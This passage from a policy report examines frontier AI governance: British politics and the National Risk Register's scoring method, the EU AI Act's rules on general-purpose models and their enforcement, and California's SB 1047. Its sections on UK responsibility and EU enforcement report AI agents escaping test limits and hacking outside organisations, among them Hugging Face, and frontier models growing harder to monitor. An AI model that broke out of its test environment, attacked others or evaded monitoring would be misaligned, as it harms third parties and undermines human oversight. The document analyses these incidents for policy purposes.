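The report helps governments in ways that a national institute's work does not. Most countries have no team able to test a frontier model, and the report gives their officials an account of the evidence that does not come from a company or a single foreign state. It also gives negotiators a common starting point. If the British institute warned of a danger on the basis of confidential tests, another government would have to take its word and might wonder whether British interests had affected the conclusion. The report's weakness is that it relies largely on published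 evidence about a technology that can change a great deal between editions, whereas an institute with early access can examine a new model before the public sees it.

Later summits gave safety less prominence. Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes a shift from safety at Bletchley to action in Paris in 2025 and impact in New Delhi in 2026, where much of the discussion was about who could benefit from AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement. In December 2025 the network of institutes took a new name without the word "safety", with Britain as its coordinator.

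### The missing bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues noted that it had not yet acted on the promise. When Parliament debated AI during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the two Houses mostly disagreed about copyright, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

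The government published an update on its AI policy on 7 September 2026, which again listed no frontier AI bill. On the same day, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and for a law to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support, which this one lacked.

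Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with a mainly domestic programme, and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may have to pay the copyright owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law is also a poor substitute for a safety law, because a company could license all its training data and still build a dangerous model.

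On 12 October Narayan was more open to legislation. In a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that institutions mattered as much as laws. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The example supports his argument about expertise, but it also supports the case for a bill, because Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them power to enter mills, whereas the AI Security Institute still relied on companies to give it access.

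In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. On 29 November the government's own AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a four-page letter about the growing risks. In 2023 companies and campaigners had brought the warning to Downing Street. In the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In The Week's round-up of press comment, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, one writer credits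 the attack and the letter together with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about the subject.

Burnham's response was much like Sunak's. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute would publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences and the protection of public services. The institute's annual budget was already about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

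Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government already had in hand. It tightens the rules for essential services and data centres and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This ready-made solution fitted the event imperfectly, because the attack had hit a government department and the government was still only offering to review whether the bill should cover government services. The bill was also no substitute for rules on the companies that develop frontier models. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported on 1 December that the government would still not commit to new laws on those companies. Sobel's text had been available for weeks, so a ready draft was evidently not enough when ministers did not want it.

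## National risk assessments: comparing AI with other hazards

Burnham turned his attention to AI after a cyberattack and a letter from his government's testing institute. The British government also has a routine method of comparing dangers, which should work the same way regardless of recent events. Officials describe what a pandemic, a flood or a terrorist attack might do, score each one on the same two scales and plot the results on a single chart. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The UK government published the current public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It has 95 entries, none specifically on AI.

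### From a hazard to a score

Officials first choose which hazards to assess, consulting scientists, intelligence agencies, companies and academics. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, they want a representative set rather than a complete list, to support "cause-agnostic" planning. This means preparing for consequences that many hazards share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. The register covers only acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, which cause damage gradually over years, go through a separate process.

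Officials then write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each hazard, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. These scenarios are not forecasts. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the examples of a two-week river flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, and a new pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. Because officials leave out highly unlikely extremes, they could exclude the AI outcome that worries some experts most, a permanent loss of control over very advanced systems, before anyone has scored it.

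The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two if the cause is malicious, because malicious threats can change much faster. Officials rely on data and modelling for floods and accidents. For attacks, they consider the attackers' intentions and capabilities and how vulnerable the targets are.

The impact score covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Officials score each kind of harm and combine the results into one figure, which depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

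| Score | Chance within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood bands and impact labels come from the 2026 guide, and the figures for deaths and costs come from the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The government appears to have kept those figures, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same limits for a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition.

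Each entry then goes on a matrix of 25 boxes, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Both scales are logarithmic, and each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one before. Officials also rate their confidence in each score and draw lines to show the uncertainty, which can be very large. For a widespread digital outage, like the one that hit computers around the world in July 2024, Infosecurity Magazine gives a likelihood from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

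Each risk has an owner, a department or other public body that is responsible for assessing it. The UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* says that the lead department also oversees policy on the risk from day to day and manages the central response if the emergency happens. Because the department is judging its own problem, it could exaggerate the risk to win money or play it down to avoid blame. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities review the assessments, which should limit both distortions.

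Scores can still change a lot between editions. The UK government rated the impact of a water supply failure as minor, the lowest band, in the 2025 edition, but as catastrophic in 2026, because further analysis suggested much larger effects on essential services. Water supply is a familiar system with plenty of records, and its score still rose four bands in eighteen months, which is a reason to be cautious about any first score for AI.

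### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. Officials wrote that it had implications for chronic and acute risks, but they did not give it a scenario or a score. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that AI was missing from the acute risks. It said AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation, all of which can cause sudden harm.

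The January 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register gives AI a few lines in a passage on chronic risks. Its two examples of the dangers are an increase in misinformation and, if Britain handles AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Misinformation is a harm that AI might do, but the loss of competitiveness would come mostly from failing to benefit from AI. Officials rarely have to consider the benefits of other hazards, such as floods, so the register's matrix has no way to weigh a hazard's benefits against its harms.

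In July 2025 the UK government published a longer treatment of AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first assessment of chronic risks. The analysis covers 26 risks, from climate change to skills shortages. Officials reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another, but did not score them. The entry on AI discusses biased decisions, lost jobs and a possible arms race between countries, but not loss of control. It also links AI to acute risks, because criminals could use it to plan more sophisticated cyberattacks and somebody might use a frontier model to design a biological weapon.

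The analysis also seems likely to become outdated quickly. It gives a doubling time of three to four months for the computing power used to train AI models, which would mean eight- to sixteenfold growth in a year. The government promised a new analysis only by the end of the Parliament.

In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios. In a companion answer in March, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) accepted that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously and referred to research at the AI Security Institute.

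The July 2026 edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). Several concern digital systems, including cyberattacks on the water industry and on data centres. The edition describes AI as making such attacks faster, cheaper and easier for beginners. Departments responsible for acute risks must now also provide evidence of how chronic (long-term) risks, including AI, affect the acute ones. AI is therefore officially a chronic risk and a factor in other risks, but not an acute risk in its own right.

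### What a place on the matrix is worth

An acute risk comes with a scenario and a list of what the country would need in order to respond. In England, 38 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and health providers, draw on the national register when they write their own. Central government keeps stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many hazards share. A chronic risk leads at most to changes in policy. A hospital can therefore prepare for a cyberattack that AI has made more likely, but it has no official public scenario for an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

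The effect on budgets is harder to establish. A department responsible for a risk scored as catastrophic presumably has a stronger case for Treasury funding, but a score does not guarantee money and is not always needed to get it. The 2026 Budget funded Burnham's plans for AI when AI was not on the matrix, and his interest probably mattered more than any register.

A high score does not guarantee preparation, and the choice of scenario can matter as much as the score. British governments had long ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but until 2023 they based the scenario on an illness like influenza. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the 2025 edition of the National Risk Register, admitted in its foreword that Covid-19 had shown the country to be less prepared than it should have been. If Britain plans for AI only as a tool for hackers, it may be badly prepared for AI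 incidents with other causes.

Responsibility for AI risk is also unclear. By September 2026 Narayan's post as AI minister covered both the Cabinet Office and a department for business and science. That month the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent him a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, asking how the government had assessed an incident in July. OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The committee had no published scenario to compare with the incident, as it would have had for a flood or a pandemic.

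### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, hazard A has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of killing 100,000 people, and hazard B has a 20 per cent chance each year of killing 500. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives the expected deaths, which is the average over a very long period. Hazard A's expected deaths are 500 a year and hazard B's are 100.

To place them on the matrix, we first convert the yearly chances into chances over five years. The chance that A does not happen in a given year is 0.995, so the chance that it does not happen in five years is 0.995 to the power of five, or about 0.975. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore about 2.5 per cent. The same calculation for B gives 67 per cent.

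| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 500 | 100 |
| Chance within five years | 2.5% | 67% |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 5 |
| Impact score, from deaths alone | 5 | 4 |

Adding the two scores puts B first, by nine to eight, and multiplying them widens the gap. But A is expected to kill five times as many people. The main reason for the discrepancy is that the top impact band has no upper limit. If the scale kept rising by a factor of five, with band 5 covering 1,001 to 5,000 deaths, then 100,000 deaths would fall in band 7. A would then score ten in total and B nine, which matches the order of their expected deaths.

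The open band also puts very different hazards in the same box. If A killed 2,000 people instead of 100,000, its expected toll would be 10 deaths a year instead of 500, but its place on the matrix would be the same, as it would be if A killed ten million. Similarly, the lowest likelihood band gives a score of 1 to both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The matrix is therefore least informative about the most extreme claims about AI, which concern very large harms whose probability people dispute by factors of a thousand or more.

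The likelihood score also depends on the length of the period assessed. If A were a deliberate attack, officials would look only two years ahead, so the chance would be just under 1 per cent and the score would fall from 3 to 2, even though the chance in any one year would be the same. It is unclear which period should apply to an AI agent that breaks into a computer network without being told to, since there is no human attacker but the event is not much like a natural hazard such as a storm either.

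Expected deaths are not the only reasonable measure. Some people would give extra weight to a disaster from which a country might never recover, and others would discount a probability that is largely guesswork. But the example shows why politicians may neglect hazards like A. A minister who held office for five years would have a better than 97 per cent chance of never facing A, and about a two in three chance of facing B.

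The argument for the open band is that the register is mainly a tool for emergency planners. Any event that could kill more than a thousand people would require the whole government to respond, so a further band might not change the plan very much. This argument is reasonable for deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, but weaker for deciding how much to spend on prevention, which should depend heavily on whether the toll would be 2,000 or 100,000.

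### The American law on global catastrophes

The United States also had a general risk assessment, first produced in 2011 and updated in 2015. The US government's *SNRA Findings* (2015) estimated risks over the following three to five years. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers risks from roughly the top of the British scale upward.

The US Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Britain's top impact band includes both, but it also includes an accident that kills more than 1,000 people. British officials also score mainly the harm to Britain, even when the event happens abroad, whereas the US definitions concern the whole world.

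According to PolicyRisk, an unofficial guide to the statute, the act requires the Department of Homeland Security and its Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess hazards that include nuclear war and severe pandemics, whether natural or engineered. The act also requires an annex on catastrophic incidents, which connects the assessment to emergency planning. Without the annex, the assessment could easily have led to no required action.

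The American definitions still leave uncertainty because "potential" sets no minimum probability, so somebody has to judge whether a route to extinction is likely enough to be worth preparing for. The high threshold also leaves out most of the harm AI could do in the near future. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be a national disaster, but it would probably not set back civilisation worldwide. A government would miss such an attack if it used only the American approach, and would have trouble distinguishing it from a far worse disaster if it used only the British one.

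### Objections to the method

Lack of data seems a good reason to attach low confidence to a score for AI, but not a sufficient reason to leave the score out. Nobody can calculate the frequency of an event that has never happened, and the House of Lords Library notes that the likelihood of loss of control and the harm it would do are uncertain. But the register already includes other events without a useful record. In 2025 officials gave a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent to a nuclear miscalculation that did not involve Britain or its allies. They can also publish a wide range, as they did for the digital outage.

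Officials have a better argument for treating AI separately, which is that probabilities and impact scores work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems, and that leaving such problems out makes the register more useful to emergency planners. This is persuasive for lost jobs or a gradual decline in public trust, where there is no single event to score and five years may be too short a period to assess. It does not fit an AI system that attacks a network over a weekend. The difficulty comes largely from treating AI as one risk, when some of its harms are chronic and others are acute.

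Assessing risks as separate scenarios can also hide how they combine. Officials group some of the most sensitive risks and plot only the average, to preserve secrecy. The Record found that the 2023 edition rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as "moderate" overall, although the group included one that could bring down the national electricity network, an outcome the same edition treated as catastrophic.

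Another problem is that AI may make many hazards slightly worse at once without changing their scores. Suppose it doubled the chance of a cyberattack from 6 to 12 per cent. The score would stay at 4 because both figures fall in the same band. If the same happened to ten hazards across six departments, the matrix might not change, although the country would be in much more danger. The new duty to provide evidence of AI's influence should help because each department has to consider it, but somebody in the centre of government would still need to combine their findings.

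The argument for cause-agnostic planning is that no government can foresee every combination of events. A hospital that has lost its computers needs paper records and spare staff whether the cause was a criminal, a software fault or an AI agent. This flexibility is probably the method's greatest strength. But cause-agnostic planning helps much more with the consequences of an AI incident than with stopping one. To stop a runaway agent, officials may need things a general stockpile doesn't provide: a quick way to reach its developer, the power to order a shutdown and knowledge of where copies of the system are running.

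Officials cite national security and commercial confidentiality as reasons for keeping some details secret, and it would clearly be foolish to publish the weak points of the electricity network. The UK government (2026) also says that it now updates its assessments continuously, so the classified version may be more up to date on AI than the published one. But McFadden justified publishing the register by saying that people could examine and challenge the assessments, which they cannot yet do for loss of control. Jarvis confirmed that the science department had scenarios for it, but he did not say how likely they were, what impact they would have or which department would take charge.

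## The European Union: adding general-purpose models to a product-safety law

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, sorted AI risks to decide how strictly to regulate each use of the technology, whereas British officials score hazards to prepare for emergencies. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with four tiers of risk. Uses in the top tier, such as "social scoring" (ranking people by their behaviour or personal characteristics), would be banned. High-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants or helps to run a power grid, would be legal under strict conditions. For chatbots, the only duty would be to tell users that they were dealing with a machine. Other uses, such as spam filters, would face no new requirements.

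The Commission took this design from the EU's rules on product safety, which cover goods such as toys and lifts. A manufacturer has to show that a product meets essential requirements before selling it, usually by following technical standards from the European standards bodies. For high-risk AI, the requirements would include data quality, documentation and human oversight. Many developers would check their own systems, and an outside body would check the remaining systems.

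This approach works only if the developer knows what the product is for. A company that sells a program for sorting CVs can test whether it treats men and women alike. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether customers will use it to sort CVs, write poems or plan a cyberattack. If the tier depended on the purpose the developer intended, the model would have no tier, and a small company that built a recruitment tool on it would have to meet the legal duties without being able to inspect the training data. If the tier depended on every possible use, almost every such model would be high-risk. Neither rule deals well with dangerous abilities that a model has before anyone chooses a use for it.

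### How the models got into the act

National governments took up the problem before ChatGPT existed. They amend EU laws in the Council, whose presidency rotates among countries every six months. In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency circulated a text that left general-purpose systems mostly outside the act, and in 2022 the French presidency proposed including them. The Council's agreed position of 6 December 2022 extended some high-risk duties to these systems, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes, but left the Commission to decide later how the duties would apply.

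OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so it can hardly have caused the Council to act. It did influence the Parliament, which had not yet settled its position when millions of voters were using the product. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties on foundation models, whatever their use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before releasing a model.

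Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 150 European companies signed an open letter claiming that the act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. One of the letter's organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral AI, a new Paris company that built language models. Germany also had a language-model developer, Aleph Alpha. In October French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI.

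By then the Parliament and Council were negotiating a common text with the Commission in meetings known as trilogues. The talks broke down over foundation models on 10 November. According to Bareis (2023), the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models only, and France, Germany and Italy refused them. The three governments wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Their joint paper, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models and have some leeway over sanctions.

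The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* found that, of the three governments, France was the most opposed to tough rules, while other countries were somewhat more flexible.

### The December bargain

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

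The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a fragment of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The number of operations is easy to check before training finishes, but it measures danger only indirectly, and the threshold catches weaker models as training methods improve.

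Both the Council and the Parliament had to approve the deal, so either could block it. The Council's voting rules explain much of the three governments' strength. A law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. To block it, opponents need at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more state, of any size.

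The Parliament could also have refused, but elections were coming in June 2024. If the talks had failed, a new Parliament would have had to decide whether to revive the act, which also covered policing, employment and much else. The deadline therefore put pressure on anyone who wanted the rest of the act, and probably more on the Parliament than on a government that would have been content with weaker rules.

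The Parliament gave up its broad risk duties for all foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that negotiators deleted most of the Parliament's proposed binding obligations in a 36-hour meeting, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only GPT-4 then met the threshold for the higher duties. The group is right that few models were affected, but it undervalues the duties on those models, which are binding and carry fines. France, Germany and Italy gave up their plan to rely on self-regulation. The Commission had to accept a law that went beyond regulating the uses of AI, but it gained direct power over developers through a new AI Office.

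The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes how member states' ambassadors considered reopening negotiations on the deal before approving it. The Parliament passed the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it unanimously in May.

### Who or what weakened the rules?

*The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (Justo-Hanani, 2022) uses process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to test explanations of it, to study the EU's reforms from 2017. It finds that economic competition, EU institutions and domestic preferences together shaped the reforms. The article appeared before ChatGPT, so it helps to explain the original proposal but not the later bargain.

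*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025) covers June 2022 to December 2023. It is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, so it deserves some caution. Google, Microsoft and other American companies lobbied heavily until June 2023, but the Parliament still made its text stricter. Over the next six months, the legislators gave up much of what they had defended. Wang attributes the change to smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which could work through their own governments, seemed more credible as sources of technical information, and shared the EU's desire for technological independence.

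The order of events supports this, but lobbyists mainly targeted the Parliament before June 2023 and a negotiation in which governments had votes afterwards. The change in results could have come from that shift as much as from the change of lobbyist. American and European companies also wanted some of the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the European start-ups were acting on Big Tech's behalf, and Microsoft did announce an investment in Mistral in February 2024. The investment is consistent with a common interest, but doesn't prove that Microsoft had directed Mistral's lobbying.

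Bareis's account also suggests that the November revolt changed less than people often suppose. The Parliament had already accepted a tiered approach when France, Germany and Italy objected, so it had begun to retreat from duties on all models before then. The three governments shifted the argument from how strict the upper tier should be to whether it should exist.

Domestic interests seem to best explain why the pressure for weaker rules became so strong in late 2023. Institutions better explain why the result was a compromise, since the three governments could threaten to block the act but could not write it alone. Competitiveness is the hardest of the three explanations to assess, because almost everyone appealed to it. A government that wanted to protect one national company would have made much the same arguments as one that sincerely feared for Europe's economy.

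### The code of practice

The act sets out the systemic-risk duties in a few sentences, so developers needed more detail on how to comply. The AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary code, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, led the group on technical measures to reduce risk while chairing the International AI Safety Report. Drafts appeared in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

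The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones to examine. The first draft put large-scale discrimination on the main list. The third moved it to the optional one, and rights groups protested. As in Britain, the rules on the most capable models came to focus mainly on extreme dangers, though the rest of the EU act still covered discrimination by high-risk systems.

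For each risk, a signatory must decide in advance what level it would accept, test the model and report to the AI Office. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it has met its legal duties, which still apply. A company that does not sign must show this by other means.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act. The code resembles the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had requested, except that the Commission can fine a company that fails to meet the underlying duties.

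### The Omnibus delay

The general-purpose duties began to apply on schedule in August 2025, but the rules on high-risk uses, the original core of the act, fell behind. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and many countries were slow to appoint their enforcement authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, as part of what it called a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the package would delay the high-risk rules until the standards and assessment bodies were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for some systems.

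The final version has fixed dates. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them, along with new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
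| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on abusive sexual content | none | 2 December 2026 |

The case for delay was that companies could not sensibly pay to comply with requirements whose details did not yet exist, and might have to redo the work when the standards arrived. Small companies would suffer most because they can least afford to do the work twice. A fixed date gives businesses more certainty than one that depends on when the standards are ready, but the same problem could recur if the standards are still not ready in 2027.

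More than 100 civil-society organisations opposed the wider package, which also proposed to loosen data protection rules. They argued that it would roll back fundamental rights in the name of simplification. On AI, the objection is that people would wait another sixteen months for protection from faulty systems that make decisions about jobs or welfare, while companies could sell those systems in the meantime. Delay also rewards companies that were late, since those that prepared on time gained nothing by it. These objections seem strongest for duties that need no technical standard, such as keeping records. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

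The act's drafters designed it to regulate particular uses of AI and added general-purpose models late. Yet by August 2026 the Commission could enforce the rules on those models, while most of the rules for high-risk uses had not yet taken effect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from a developer, obtain access to a model to test it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine under the general-purpose rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The 7 per cent limit that press reports sometimes attach to the whole act applies to banned practices. Older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data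 Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

On its help page for the act, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists that helps the Commission, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. But Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030.

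In July 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission privately before the news became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A European association of small technology companies complained to Soares that Europe's public response had been "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also had to consider how the US would react, since Donald Trump had just threatened the EU with "a very big price" for fining Google under a different law.

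The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to the 24th, and *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to the 29th. The 24th is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

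The Commission titled each request a "Simple request for information", which makes its legal force a little confusing. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. However, Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as formal and legally binding, and the act allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to supply requested information. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

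Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' attacks, and raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test, on which lawyers disagree. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which favours the companies if the model was unreleased. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks arising from development as well as from sale and use. Its drafters started from a product-safety law, in which danger usually begins when somebody sells the product, whereas an agent that attacks another company from inside a laboratory can do harm before there is a product to regulate.

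In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Pour Demain and other groups responded with an open letter calling for the full range of sanctions if necessary, and for the EU to develop its own ways to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

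By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or formal finding that a developer had broken the general-purpose rules. Four months is not long for an EU investigation, and the procedures were unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the Commission was drafting rules that would give it five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps could restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

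## California: from a vetoed bill to a model for other states

In California, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover only the most capable AI models, and introduced it in February 2024. The EU, by contrast, had added its rules on general-purpose models to a law it had designed for something else. No disaster had prompted Wiener's bill, but leading researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. President Joe Biden had also issued an executive order on AI, from which Wiener borrowed heavily, but Congress had passed no law of its own.

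### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Its compute threshold was ten times the EU's, and a model with a trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The bill also covered some models that developers made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, if that work cost more than $10 million.

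The vetoed bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" remained, it could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

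The bill held developers to the legal standard of reasonable care. A court could ask whether a developer had taken sensible precautions, partly by comparing its protocol with those of similar companies, but the developer did not have to prove that its model was harmless. An earlier version had demanded "reasonable assurance", which sounded more like a guarantee. In the summer of 2024, after objections from industry, Wiener softened the wording and removed the threat of perjury charges and a proposed state division for frontier models.

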